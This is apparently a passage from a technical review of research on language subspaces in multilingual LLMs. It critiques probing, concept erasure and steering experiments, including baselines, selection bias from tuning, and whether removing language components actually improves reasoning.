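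A third option is to randomly reassign the eleven language labels among the eleven versions of each problem, then run MEAN-SVD as before. Each shuffled "language" is then a mixture of all eleven, so the language effect nearly cancels. The new means differ very little, but MEAN-SVD still returns ten directions. These tend to follow the directions along which translations vary most, which makes them a stricter baseline than uniformly random ones. Repeating the shuffle several hundred times would show how much the estimator captures by chance.

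The shuffle has to stay within each problem so that every shuffled language still covers the same content. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) applies the same principle to probes that predict whether copying a hidden state from a written chain of thought will let the model recover the right answer. States from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well using position alone. The control therefore shuffles the labels only among states at the same position.

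This shuffle would not work for DIFFPCA, which uses only which states belong to the same problem, so shuffling language labels within problems gives exactly the same subspace. A suitable null would instead group eleven different English problems as if they were translations of one another. Punglia and colleagues compare their subspaces with random ones and with ACTIVATION-PCA, but not with either of these nulls.

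### Matching the amount removed

A null comparison for the effect of removing the language subspace should also remove an equally large part of the hidden state. Suppose a ten-dimensional language subspace contains 20% of the average squared length of the states. Ten random directions contain only 0.28%, so removing them barely changes the states and shows little about how a larger removal would affect the model.

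It is better to build the null from random mixtures of high-variance directions than from completely random directions. We can draw the mixtures ten at a time and keep the sets that remove about 20%. If the high-variance directions come from English states alone, this null has the same rank and removes the same amount without using any differences between languages. A completely random subspace would need a rank of 717 to remove 20%, so it would no longer match in rank. Keeping ten random directions and raising the strength λ to about 8.5 would change the state by the same amount, but it would reverse the component inside the subspace and make it 7.5 times as long instead of deleting it.

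Removing a random subspace may look harmless mainly because it removes so little. Belrose and colleagues removed part-of-speech information from the input to every layer of LLaMA-7B, which raised the model's loss from 0.69 to 1.73 bits per byte of text. Removing random subspaces of the same rank left the loss at 0.69. By contrast, *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (2026) steered an open model, OLMo, by adding a vector of a chosen strength to its states. Even a vector in a random direction changed the outcome measure by 6.6 percentage points at one strength and 7.8 at a higher one.

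One random subspace is enough as a control for capture, since in thousands of dimensions nearly all random subspaces of the same rank capture a similarly tiny share. Measuring the effect on a model's performance takes several draws. *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions* (2023) kept only a few random directions of the states in a model that judges whether one sentence follows from another. With as few as three directions, accuracy could match the original model's or fall far below it, depending on the draw. *Leaving the Cave by Breaking the Symmetry* (2026) averages its random control over five subspaces.

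### Capture in four models

Punglia and colleagues measured capture in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, GLM-Z1-9B and R1-Distill-7B, a small model distilled from DeepSeek's reasoning model R1. In all four, rank-ten capture fell through the intermediate layers and rose again toward the output. It was lowest between 51% and 67% of the way through the model. At those layers, it was:

| Model | MATH, MEAN-SVD | MATH, DIFFPCA | MGSM, MEAN-SVD | MGSM, DIFFPCA |
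|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 43.1% | 47.9% | 29.7% | 35.2% |
| Qwen3-8B | 59.2% | 60.8% | 44.8% | 46.2% |
| R1-Distill-7B | 45.9% | 49.4% | 24.0% | 29.6% |
| GLM-Z1-9B | 41.5% | 47.9% | 32.8% | 39.5% |

These figures are far above the random level. But the MATH columns use held-out problems from the same collection as the fitting problems, so roughly 41% to 59% of the squared difference between translations at these layers must be interaction or noise. Unless nearly all of it is noise, translation is far from the constant shift that the additive model assumes.

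Results at higher ranks support this. At layer 18 of Qwen2.5, DIFFPCA captured 47.9% of the difference on held-out MATH at rank 10, 56.5% at rank 20 and 74.0% at rank 100. The first ten directions add an average of 4.8 percentage points each, and the next ninety add 0.29 each, which is still about ten times what a random direction adds. The language means span only ten dimensions, so most of the gain beyond rank 10 must come from patterns that depend on the problem, or on the wording of its translation, and that recur across many problems.

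MEAN-SVD captured 9 to 22 points less on MGSM than on MATH, even though the subspaces for the MGSM test were fitted on twice as many problems. Fitting on more data should raise capture if it has any effect, so the change of corpus is the more likely cause. MGSM differences might contain more interaction and noise, or the MGSM language means might differ in directions that the MATH means don't span.

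On MGSM, ACTIVATION-PCA captured a surprisingly high 26.5% in R1-Distill and 34.6% in GLM, more than MEAN-SVD did in either model. DIFFPCA captured more than ACTIVATION-PCA in all four models, but by only 3.1 points in R1-Distill and 4.9 in GLM. ACTIVATION-PCA may do well partly because it can include directions of interaction, which MEAN-SVD averages away. Still, most of the capture did not require language labels, and Punglia and colleagues conclude that capture alone does not establish that a subspace is specific to language.

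### Frozen and retrained probes

A probe gives a more direct test of whether language information remains. Punglia and colleagues trained a logistic regression to identify which of the eleven languages an MGSM question was written in, using the question's hidden states. It reached 100% accuracy on unedited states. They then projected out a subspace and tested the edited states with both a frozen probe, which keeps the weights it learned from unedited states, and a retrained probe, which learns new weights from edited ones.

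Frozen and retrained probes can give opposite results. Suppose the English states lie very close to (0, 0) and the French ones very close to (10, 0.1). Logistic regression usually penalizes large weights, so it relies on the first number, where a small weight is enough to separate the languages. If an edit sets the first number to zero, the frozen probe performs at chance. A retrained probe can still use the second number and, with enough data, identify the language of every state.

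A linear classifier with 3,584 inputs can fit almost any labelling of the 2,200 states each probe trains on, so accuracy on those states would mean little. The evaluation therefore uses grouped cross-validation. It divides the 250 MGSM problems into five sets of 50, trains on four and tests on the fifth, and repeats this until each set has served as the test set. All eleven versions of a problem stay in the same set, as in the split of MATH.

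To find the accuracy that guessing gives, Punglia and colleagues shuffled the language labels five times and repeated the procedure. This permutation floor came out between 8.6% and 9.3%, close to the expected one in eleven. With rank-ten subspaces and complete removal, the frozen probes gave the following accuracies, at the layer where MEAN-SVD's capture on MATH was lowest:

| Subspace removed | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-8B | R1-Distill-7B | GLM-Z1-9B |
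|---|---|---|---|---|
| MEAN-SVD | 35.7% | 24.3% | 94.6% | 33.7% |
| DIFFPCA | 44.1% | 29.6% | 92.5% | 49.4% |
| ACTIVATION-PCA | 36.4% | 18.6% | 99.2% | 29.1% |
| Random | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The retrained probes reached 100% in every one of these cases, and at least 99.7% across all the layers, ranks and strengths tested.

In Qwen3 and GLM, removing the unlabelled components hurt the frozen probe at least as much as removing the MEAN-SVD subspace did, and in Qwen2.5 it hurt nearly as much. The frozen probe's poor performance after MEAN-SVD removal therefore doesn't show that the method removed most of the language information from these three models. The random subspace is a weak comparison because removing it takes away so little of the state.

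Frozen accuracy doesn't follow capture either. At the layers in the table, MEAN-SVD captured slightly more of the translation differences in R1-Distill than in Qwen2.5, yet removing its subspace hardly affected the R1-Distill probe. Across layers, frozen accuracy after MEAN-SVD removal was lowest at layer 0 or 1, whereas capture was lowest in the middle layers.

Even more oddly, removing more directions can restore the frozen probe's accuracy. In R1-Distill, the probe was 92.5% accurate after the removal of ten DIFFPCA directions and 99.5% accurate after the removal of 100, which included the first ten. Removing directions cannot add information, so the information needed for 99.5% accuracy was still present when only ten had been removed.

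One likely reason is that orthogonal projection also shifts the average state. Suppose every state has 10 as its first number, while the second is −1 in English and 1 in French. A classifier that labels a state French whenever 0.2 times the first number plus the second exceeds 2 is always right. After the first axis is removed, the scores are −1 and 1, so the classifier labels every state English and its accuracy falls to 50%, even though the removed axis held no language information. Removing further directions might shift the scores back. The mean-preserving projection UUᵀ(h − μ) avoids shifting the average, so repeating the frozen test with it would show how much of the accuracy loss comes from the shift.

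The retrained probes are more informative, but many of their results were predictable because some of the differences between language means remained. Partial removal leaves some in place, and removing a MEAN-SVD subspace of rank below ten generally does too. It is more surprising that, in some cases, the probe still makes almost no mistakes after removing MEAN-SVD's full ten-dimensional subspace.

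### Information inside, outside and about something else

A probe retrained after the subspace is removed measures the information that remains outside it. *A framework for analyzing concept representations in neural models* (Naowarat, Tang and Goldwater, 2026) calls this probe's accuracy "leakage" and recommends also measuring "retention", the accuracy of a probe given only the component inside the subspace. Leakage and retention can both be high, because a hidden state can hold the same information inside and outside the subspace.

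They show this with short biographies that BERT, an encoder for English text, had turned into vectors. They estimated a subspace for the gender of the person described, once from a classifier's weights and once with LEACE:

| Gender subspace from | Accuracy inside | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|
| Classifier weights | 99.3% | 98.7% |
| LEACE | 99.3% | 58.6% |

Always guessing the more common gender gives 53.5% accuracy. Either subspace is enough to predict gender almost perfectly, but only LEACE's leaves little information about gender outside it. Punglia and colleagues report only the accuracy outside the language subspace, so their result is compatible with a subspace that identifies every language correctly while a second copy of the information exists elsewhere.

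Naowarat and colleagues also measure damage to other information, which they call interference. Erasing gender with LEACE raised the error in predicting which of 28 professions a person had only from 25.3% to 26.5%, but erasing profession raised the error in predicting gender from 0.9% to 15.1%. The profession subspace has up to 27 dimensions, compared with one for gender, so it can overlap more with other information.

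To test the non-overlap claim with this measure, one could train a probe to predict which arithmetic operation a problem needs first, and compare its error before and after removing the language subspace. A large increase in error would mean that the language subspace contains information about the solution that isn't available elsewhere in linear form. Little or no increase would be weaker evidence for non-overlap, because the removed subspace might still contain a copy of that information.

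### Control tasks

Researchers had already worried that a probe's accuracy might reflect what the probe can learn more than what the hidden states contain. *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed checking this by comparing two tasks. In the first, probes learned to predict each word's part of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model. In the second, the control task, they learned to predict a random label assigned to each distinct word and kept the same wherever the word occurred. A probe can succeed at the control task only by recognizing words and memorizing their labels.

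A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control. A neural network with one hidden layer scored 97.3% and 92.8%. The network was hardly better at parts of speech but much better at memorizing, so its high accuracy is weaker evidence that ELMo encodes parts of speech. Hewitt and Liang call the difference between a probe's real and control scores its selectivity.

The comparison has limits. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control is unlike natural language because it gives a word such as "love" the same label every time, even though the word can be a noun or a verb. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy fell substantially when the vectors came from a randomly initialized model, so control accuracy depends on the representation as well as the probe.

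Memorization can't explain the language results of Punglia and colleagues, because the probes had never seen the test problems and the permutation floor was near 9%. It is a serious concern when a probe tests for a property that several languages share. A probe for script, for example, could learn to recognize each of the eleven languages and memorize which five use the Latin alphabet. The matching control task would assign five randomly chosen languages to one group and the other six to a second group, which can be done in 462 ways. If the probe learns the random groupings as easily as the real one, its accuracy is not evidence that the states represent script.

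### Removing direction after direction

If a retrained probe still succeeds, one can remove the directions it uses and train another. Iterative nullspace projection (INLP) turns this into a procedure:

1. Train a linear classifier to predict the property.
2. Project out the directions spanned by its weights.
3. Train a new classifier on what remains, and repeat until it does no better than always choosing the most common label.

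Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, used INLP to test whether a model relies on the information that a probe can read. They removed a linguistic property from BERT's 768-dimensional final states and measured how well the model could still predict words. As a control, they removed the same number of random directions. Accuracy was about 94% before any removal.

| Property removed | Directions removed | Word prediction afterwards | Random control |
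|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation to another word | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 12 categories | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |

A probe could identify the start of a phrase with 85.1% accuracy, compared with 59.3% for guessing, but removing this information did no harm. A model can therefore hold information that it doesn't use, at least from that layer onward. It may also not use the language information that remains after MEAN-SVD. The presence of that information refutes containment, but leaves open whether the model uses it to choose its words or to solve the problem.

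The first row shows how much damage the method can do. Removing 738 of 768 directions leaves only 30, and word prediction collapses even when the removed directions are random. INLP often removes far more than necessary. When Belrose and colleagues applied it to part of speech in BERT, a classifier still beat guessing after 20 rounds had removed 360 dimensions. LEACE made the property undetectable to linear classifiers by removing only 17. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (2025), random projections harmed the main task more than INLP did in two out of three cases. They never did more harm than LEACE or mean projection, which removes the differences between class means directly.

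The number of INLP rounds is not a reliable measure of how many dimensions language occupies. *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension* (2026) shows that stretching the coordinates can change the count without changing the information. For a property with two values, removing one direction is always enough to equalize the means.

### Missing information or a failure to transfer?

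LEACE's theorem rules out a successful linear probe only on the MATH states that MEAN-SVD used, but Punglia and colleagues probed states from MGSM. The language information that remained could therefore come from errors in the estimated MATH means or from a real difference between the two corpora.

A rough calculation shows how much estimation error could explain. Suppose the states in each language follow a normal distribution with the same covariance Σ. The estimated difference between two language means, based on n problems, is off by some error vector e. Once the estimated difference is gone, the true means can differ only because of e. How well a linear classifier can exploit this depends on

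D² = eᵀΣ⁻¹e ≈ 2d/n

and the best possible accuracy for two equally common languages is Φ(D/2), where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. With d = 3,584 and n = 7,500, D² is 0.96 and the accuracy is 69%. This is a generous estimate. It treats the samples in the two languages as independent, whereas much of the error cancels between translations of the same problems. It also assumes that the classifier knows e, which a real probe would have to learn from 2,200 states.

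The retrained probe for Qwen2.5 distinguished all eleven languages without error at layer 18, so estimation error can explain little of its success. Most of the surviving information probably comes from differences between MATH and MGSM. The two datasets differ in problem type and kind of translator, so the direction from English to Swahili could easily differ between them.

The results of Naowarat and colleagues fit this explanation. In their standard setup, they estimate the subspace, train the probe and test it on three separate sets of data. In the BERT experiment, all three sets came from the same collection of biographies, and after LEACE erased profession, the probe's accuracy fell exactly to the level of guessing, 30.0%. They also erased the identity of speech sounds from HuBERT, a speech model. The sounds were the same throughout, but the subspace was estimated on different speakers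 than those used for the probe. This change of speakers was enough to leave part of the information behind, and accuracy fell from 87.8% to 29.6%, still well above the 7.8% expected from guessing.

A direct test would split the MATH problems three ways, for example 5,000 to estimate the subspace, 1,250 to train the probe and 1,250 to test it. The probe must be trained on separate problems because the theorem guarantees that it would fail if trained on the first 5,000. If accuracy on the test problems falls close to the 9% floor, the subspace contains the linear language information in MATH but doesn't transfer to MGSM. If accuracy stays near 100%, the subspace misses information even in MATH, and the assumptions behind the calculation are wrong. Repeating the test with fewer problems for estimating the subspace would show how much estimation error contributes.

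Estimating the subspace on MGSM instead is less useful, because 250 problems are too few. According to the formula, if half of them are used for fitting, estimation error alone could give the probe an accuracy above 99.9%. GSM8K is a better option because its training set contains thousands of problems of the same kind. Translating these with Google Translate, estimating the subspace from them and probing MGSM would keep the type of problem similar and change mainly the translator. If the probe then failed, the type of problem would be the main reason the MATH subspace didn't transfer. If it still succeeded, the difference between machine and professional translation would be the more likely reason.

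## Removing the language subspace while the model solves problems

For the probe tests, Punglia and colleagues edited stored hidden states and gave them to a classifier, so the language model never used the edited states. Testing whether the language part interferes with reasoning requires editing the states while the model solves a problem. Zhao and colleagues did this with ten open models and presented the results at NeurIPS 2025, a machine learning conference.

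### How the edit works during a run

The edit is h′ = h − λUUᵀh, applied at every layer in two bands. In the middle layers, λ lies between 0 and 0.4, which shrinks the language component. In the upper layers, λ lies between −0.4 and 0, which enlarges the component to keep the response in the language of the question. With λ = −0.3, for example, the edit increases the state's component in the language subspace at that layer by 30%. Zhao and colleagues call this re-injecting the language component, although it does not restore what the middle layers removed.

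The edit's effect compounds because it repeats at every layer in a band. Punglia and colleagues used the same scheme for the 28 layers of Qwen2.5-7B, with layers 10 to 19 as the middle band and layers 20 to 27 as the upper one. If the language subspace were the same at all these layers and no block wrote anything new into it, the ten middle layers at λ = 0.3 would leave 0.7¹⁰, or about 3%, of the language component. The eight upper layers would then multiply the remainder by 1.3⁸, or about 8, bringing it back to 23% of its original size. Real blocks do write into the subspace, so more of the component survives, but the edit is still stronger than a single 30% reduction.

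According to the appendix of Zhao and colleagues' paper, the edit changes only the prompt tokens, though the main text describes it as focusing on the last one. The model then writes its solution without further edits, but the edit still affects the solution because attention blocks read the edited prompt states at every step. The model also predicts the first token of its response directly from the edited state at the end of the prompt. If that token is English, the rest of the response will probably be English too.

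### Results in ten models

The main test was MGSM, the 250 grade-school problems in eleven languages. Zhao and colleagues used an automatic language identifier, GlotLID, to measure language fidelity, the share of responses in the language of the question. The averages over the eleven languages were:

| Model | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Fidelity before | Fidelity after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
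| Qwen-2.5-3B | 56.36% | 58.51% | 90.33% | 91.20% |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 69.82% | 70.76% | 79.75% | 84.44% |
| Qwen-3-1.7B | 68.11% | 69.67% | 27.78% | 27.64% |
| Qwen-3-4B | 79.56% | 80.04% | 27.30% | 27.31% |
| Qwen-3-8B | 84.15% | 85.42% | 27.24% | 27.27% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 56.11% | 58.51% | 90.98% | 92.18% |
| R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 44.69% | 48.19% | 84.44% | 84.44% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 65.24% | 67.24% | 93.93% | 95.20% |
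| GLM-Z1-9B | 69.64% | 71.16% | 55.96% | 56.04% |
| QwQ-32B | 83.31% | 84.62% | 56.44% | 60.47% |

Accuracy rose in every model, by 1.7 points on average. For Qwen-2.5-7B, the gain was 26 more correct answers out of 2,750, and the gap between English and Swahili narrowed only from 75.6 points to 72.8. Zhao and colleagues write that Swahili accuracy rose by more than 10% in several models and more than doubled in some cases, but on MGSM these are relative changes. The largest Swahili gain was 3.2 points, which in R1-Distill-Llama-8B doubled the number of correct answers from 8 to 16.

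The gains were larger on two other benchmarks, XWinograd and M-MMLU. In XWinograd, the model has to use common sense to choose which of two options fills a gap in a sentence. M-MMLU consists of machine-translated exam questions. Zhao and colleagues tested XWinograd in five languages and M-MMLU in eight. Average accuracy rose by 1.0 to 5.9 points on XWinograd and by 0.5 to 4.0 points on M-MMLU. Zhao and colleagues suggest that interference from language is especially harmful when a task depends on subtle context or factual knowledge.

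The English results do not fit this explanation well. If the edit mainly helps a model use abilities it already has in English, English questions should benefit least. On XWinograd, English accuracy rose by 2.3 points on average over the ten models, while Russian accuracy rose by only 1.3. R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which gained the most on MGSM, improved from 79.2% to 84.8% in English, a larger gain than in any other language except Thai. English states also have a component in the language subspace, which could interfere with reasoning too, but the cause might equally be something unrelated to language.

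Zhao and colleagues also compared the edit with reinforcement learning on the translated MATH problems. Qwen-2.5-3B reached 60.33% on MGSM after this training and 59.02% with the edit. The difference was largest in Bengali, where training raised accuracy from 35.2% to 53.2% and the edit raised it to 40.8%. Their other comparison, with fine-tuning on worked solutions, is less reliable. All eleven of its accuracies are exact multiples of ten, as one would expect if the test used ten problems per language instead of 250.

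Average fidelity rose in eight of the ten models and fell slightly in one, which seems to rule out that the edited models simply answered in English more often. But average accuracy and average fidelity don't determine how many responses were both correct and in the right language. For Qwen-2.5-7B, that share could be anywhere from 49.57% to 69.82% before the edit and from 55.20% to 70.76% after it. That share could therefore have fallen even though accuracy and fidelity both rose.

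The three Qwen-3 models initially rarely kept to the question's language, so a switch to English could explain little of their gain. Their fidelity of about 27.3% is almost exactly three in eleven, as if they always kept to the question's language for three of the eleven languages and never for the rest. The five models with an initial fidelity below 60% gained 1.2 points on average, and the other five gained 2.2. This difference would be expected if some of the gain came from switching languages, but the models with low fidelity were also mostly more accurate and had less room to improve.

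### The dose, the layer and the drift toward English

Zhao and colleagues also varied the strength of the edit in three models, Qwen-2.5-7B, R1-Distill-Qwen-7B and QwQ-32B. MGSM accuracy rose as they removed more of the language component and fell as they amplified it, most steeply in QwQ-32B. This is some of the best evidence that the edit has a real effect, because a harmful disturbance in an arbitrary direction would probably lower accuracy whether it was added or subtracted, and picking the best result from many would not produce a consistent trend.

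However, the models drifted toward English as the removal strength increased. In QwQ-32B, fidelity on Thai questions fell from 90% to below 40% at high strengths, while accuracy rose by more than 10 points. Fidelity also fell steeply in Bengali and Swahili but stayed nearly perfect in English and Chinese. So the larger gains came when the model was responding less often in the language of the question.

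The two curves may describe different edits. According to the appendix, the dose analysis focused on the middle layers for accuracy and on the upper layers for fidelity. If this means that the accuracy curve comes from middle-layer edits and the fidelity curve from upper-layer edits, one can't combine them to see how much fidelity drops for a given gain in accuracy.

In a separate experiment, Zhao and colleagues moved the starting layer of the edit from the bottom of the network to the top. Removal improved accuracy from most starting layers, and the output language stayed stable in the lower and middle ones. In the upper layers, language fidelity dropped sharply in both the written reasoning and the final answer. They conclude that the middle layers offer the best trade-off. The result fits the finding by Wendler and colleagues that words in the requested language become probable only in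 the last layers. It also suggests that the model uses some of the removed information to choose the language of its response, as the claim of separate use requires. The claim also requires that the model not need this information to solve the problem. Testing that would require a null subspace for comparison, because many small edits might leave accuracy intact. The preprint doesn't report an edit with a random subspace in its main text or appendices.

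### How much the search could have added

Zhao and colleagues chose the two strengths by a grid search "to find the best results", and the appendix mentions no separate set of problems for this search. If they searched on the test problems, some of the improvement would be luck.

Punglia and colleagues inspected the code that Zhao and colleagues released for analysing the search. For each language separately, it selects the pair of strengths with the highest value of

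2(A − A₀) + (F − F₀)

where A and F are the accuracy and fidelity with the edit, and A₀ and F₀ are the values without it. The release doesn't identify which version of the code produced the published numbers, so Punglia and colleagues treat this as a finding about the public code only. The rule never selects "no edit", and it accepts a loss of accuracy if fidelity rises by more than twice as much. Either feature could explain why Bengali accuracy in Qwen-2.5-7B fell from 67.6% to 64.4% after an edit that was supposed to be the best available.

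We can estimate how much such a search would gain from edits that do nothing useful. Suppose an edit changes whether the answer is correct on 25 of the 250 problems, and each change is equally likely to help or hurt. The change in the number of correct answers then has a standard deviation of √25 = 5 problems, or 2 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of ten useless settings would seem to raise accuracy by about 3 points. The rule in the released code selects partly for chance gains in fidelity, so the figure would be about 2.8 points under that rule if fidelity were equally noisy and independent of accuracy.

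This figure is a rough upper limit for ten settings, because neighbouring strengths produce similar edits and tend to change the same answers. If the scores of any two settings have correlation ρ, the expected gain is multiplied by √(1 − ρ), which gives 2.2 points at ρ = 0.5 and 1.0 at ρ = 0.9. Testing more than ten settings would raise the expected gain.

This bias remains after averaging over eleven languages if the search picks a separate setting for each one, because every language contributes its own lucky result. If all eleven had to share one setting, good luck in some languages would offset bad luck in others. The standard deviation of the average would be 2/√11 = 0.6 points, and the best of ten settings would gain only about 0.9 points by chance. Most of the reported average gains on MGSM, which range from 0.5 to 3.5 points, are no larger than a separate search for each language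 could produce by chance.

The assumption that 10% of answers change is plausible. Zhao and colleagues report the unedited Qwen-2.5-3B's Japanese accuracy as 59.6% in one table and 56.0% in another. Punglia and colleagues ran the same test with two random seeds on the unedited GLM-Z1-9B, which samples its responses at random. The share of responses that were correct and in the right language was 70.44% with one seed and 73.78% with the other. Each share is an average over 2,250 responses, and the 3.3-point difference is five times the standard deviation that independent changes in 10% of the answers would produce.

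Chance could also explain the larger gains on XWinograd and M-MMLU, because it affects scores more on smaller tests. The published accuracies are consistent with tests of 200 questions per language, except for French in XWinograd, where they are consistent with 83. The most striking French gain, from 62.7% to 73.5% in Qwen-2.5-7B, would then be nine more correct answers. For 83 questions, the same calculation gives an expected gain of 5.3 points from picking the best of ten settings that have no real effect.

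### Correct answers in the right language

A model can fail a question in Thai by giving a wrong answer in Thai or the right answer in English. *LinguaMap* (Tamo, Carlander-Reuterfelt and colleagues, 2026) treats these as distinct failures and calls the second the "language consistency bottleneck". Joint accuracy counts both as failures because it requires a correct response in the language of the question.

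Punglia and colleagues measured joint accuracy for 37 versions of the edit in Qwen2.5-7B, varying the method for estimating the subspace (MEAN-SVD or DIFFPCA), the subspace's rank, the removal operator and the strength. Each version used the same schedule in all languages. The researchers set the strengths on MATH without looking at MGSM results. A dose of 1 matches the reference schedule of λ = 0.3 in the middle layers and −0.3 in the upper ones. A dose of 0.5 halves the squared length of the change to the states, which corresponds to a λ of about 0.21.

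| Version | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 62.80% | 99.82% | 62.62% |
| Highest accuracy: MEAN-SVD, rank 10, dose 0.5 | 65.75% | 80.58% | 53.82% |
| Highest joint accuracy: MEAN-SVD, rank 1, dose 1 | 64.47% | 99.31% | 64.22% |

The version with the highest accuracy gained 2.95 points of accuracy but lost 8.80 points of joint accuracy. Before the edit, almost every correct answer was in the question's language. Afterwards, 11.9% of all responses were correct but in another language or one the scoring could not identify. Enlarging the language component in the upper layers was evidently not enough to keep the output language stable.

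These averages do not show that switching languages made the answers correct. Among the responses that switched out of the question's language, 61% were correct, compared with 67% of those that stayed in it. The switches may have been concentrated in languages where the model was weak, in which case 61% could still be an improvement. Checking this would require the model's accuracy on the same questions before the edit.

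Only 12 of the 37 versions raised average accuracy, and only three raised joint accuracy. After a correction for testing 37 versions, one improvement on each measure remained statistically significant. The rank-one edit raised joint accuracy by 1.60 points, or about 44 of 2,750 responses. The correction makes luck alone an unlikely explanation, but it doesn't adjust the size of the estimate, which is probably too high because this was the best of 37 results on the same problems. Punglia and colleagues call for confirmation on held-out data.

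The narrowest edit, which removed a single direction, did best. One direction can account for only a small part of what distinguishes eleven languages, so this result gives little support to the idea that removing language more completely improves reasoning. Punglia and colleagues suggest that broader edits also damage features that keep the model writing in the requested language, but they didn't test this.

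The unedited model reached the 512-token limit in most Telugu responses and 36.8% of Bengali ones, which complicates the comparison. An edit that moves a response into English, or just shortens it, can raise accuracy by letting the model finish. In 112 of the 407 combinations of edit and language, the share of responses that reached the limit changed by more than five percentage points. Punglia and colleagues flagged these cases but didn't correct the scores. Repeating the runs with a much higher limit would show how much of the effect remains.

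Punglia and colleagues stress that their fidelity losses do not overturn the gains that Zhao and colleagues reported, because the protocols differ. Zhao and colleagues tuned the strengths, apparently for each language, in a way that favored fidelity. The unedited model also started from different scores. In the tests by Zhao and colleagues, it had an accuracy of 69.82% and a fidelity of 79.75%. In the tests by Punglia and colleagues, which gave it eight worked examples in the question's language, it had an accuracy of 62.80% and a fidelity of 99.82%, so fidelity had almost no room to rise.

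### Changing the prompt instead of the states

If an edit raises accuracy by moving the model into English, then English text in the prompt should have a similar effect. Punglia and colleagues tested this without editing any hidden states. They left each question in its original language but replaced the eight worked examples and the cue for the answer with English versions. In another condition, they also replaced the question with its English version. The table shows the changes in percentage points, averaged over nine languages (the eleven without English and Chinese):

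| Model | Accuracy | Fidelity | Joint accuracy | Accuracy with the question also in English |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | +1.78 | −64.71 | −40.49 | +27.02 |
| Qwen3-8B, thinking | +1.87 | −80.44 | −65.24 | +14.09 |
| Qwen3-8B, no thinking | +1.42 | −72.36 | −53.29 | +20.04 |
| R1-Distill-7B | +1.07 | −22.49 | −6.71 | +32.58 |
| GLM-Z1-9B | +6.53 | −76.76 | −55.73 | +25.91 |

English examples alone raised accuracy in every model by about as much as the edits did, and sharply reduced fidelity. Chinese examples raised accuracy by 3.42 points in Qwen2.5 and 2.58 in R1-Distill, but lowered it slightly in GLM and in Qwen3 with thinking on. A change of language can therefore produce gains of this size, though the edits may raise accuracy in a different way.

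The last column is perhaps more informative about reasoning. With English examples in both conditions, accuracy was much higher when the question was in English than when it was in the original language. Much of the difficulty therefore seems to come from understanding the question, and less from the language in which the model writes its solution. If the Swahili state already contained the problem in usable form and the language component only interfered, removing that component should recover much of this gap. The best edit in Qwen2.5 gained about 3 points, compared with 27 for an English question. Either the edit removes very little of the interference, or the states for many non-English questions lack information that the model needs.

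Losing the requested language is not inevitable. Punglia and colleagues kept the English examples for GLM but added an instruction to give the final answer and explanation in the language of the question. Accuracy rose from 70.76% with the original prompt to 74.62%, and fidelity rose from 94.53% to 97.02%. Joint accuracy was less consistent:

| Prompt for GLM-Z1-9B | Joint accuracy, first seed | Joint accuracy, second seed |
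|---|---|---|
| Everything in the question's language | 70.44% | 73.78% |
| English examples | 14.71% | 15.47% |
| English examples and instruction | 72.49% | 72.04% |
| Chinese examples and instruction | 59.69% | 57.60% |

The instruction clearly restored the output language, but with English examples it did better than the original prompt for one seed and worse for the other. So the model can use examples in one language and explain its answer in another, which is some evidence for separate use. This is not evidence that the separation lies in any particular subspace. It also doesn't show which language the model used for the intermediate steps, because the scoring ignores any completed block of visible reasoning.

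### Steering toward English and toward the target language

Instead of deleting the language component, one can push the state in a chosen direction. *Language-Specific Latent Process Hinders Cross-Lingual Performance* (2025) proposes this as a test of whether models share knowledge better when they process other languages as they process English. For each language m, the method subtracts the average last-token state for a set of multiple-choice questions from the average for their English versions. The result is a steering vector, v. During the run, it adds a multiple of that vector:

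h′ = h + γv

A positive γ pushes the state toward English, and a negative γ pushes it further into language m. The paper hypothesizes that a shared space exists and lies closest to English, so a positive γ should give the model better access to shared knowledge and a negative γ should make its answers in different languages diverge. Since the model gives its choice in the next token, it can't benefit from writing out a solution in English.

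At γ = 1, steering moves the average state of language m exactly onto the English average. Removing the language subspace by projection has a similar effect. Zhao and colleagues found that it moved the other languages toward English and hardly moved English. Unlike projection, steering preserves the differences among the states of one language. If both edits move states toward English, a gain from either could mean that the model reasons better in a language-neutral space or that it reasons better in English. An edit that moved all languages to a point equally far from each would help distinguish these explanations.

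Moving states away from English can also help. *Language Steering for Multilingual In-Context Learning* (2026) used prompts with worked examples in English and a question in another language, and steered the examples toward the question's language with one vector per language. The tests covered 19 languages in all, and performance improved in every combination of three models and three datasets. This is hard to explain if language-specific components are just noise, because adding one improved performance. The difficulty may come from a mismatch between the examples and the question, which moving either one toward the other would reduce.

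### Interference, English, disturbance or luck

Interference may still explain part of the gains. The trend with the dose supports this, as do the gains in the Qwen-3 models, which had mostly left the question's language before the edit. But language-specific processing must also help in some way. In *Disentangling Language Understanding and Reasoning Structures in Cross-lingual Chain-of-Thought Prompting*, Tran, Vu and colleagues deactivated neurons that they had identified as serving reasoning in particular languages, which led to performance disparities of up to 27.4% across languages. They describe these neurons as essential. Removing Zhao and colleagues' subspace might leave the function of these neurons intact, since neurons are not the same as directions in the residual stream, but nobody has shown that it does.

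Switching to an easier language better explains the gains that came with a sharp loss of fidelity. QwQ-32B's accuracy in Thai rose by over 10 points, but most of its responses were no longer in Thai, and the most accurate edit in Qwen2.5 lowered joint accuracy. Switching languages can't explain the improvement on English questions, and it doesn't readily explain gains where fidelity stayed the same or rose.

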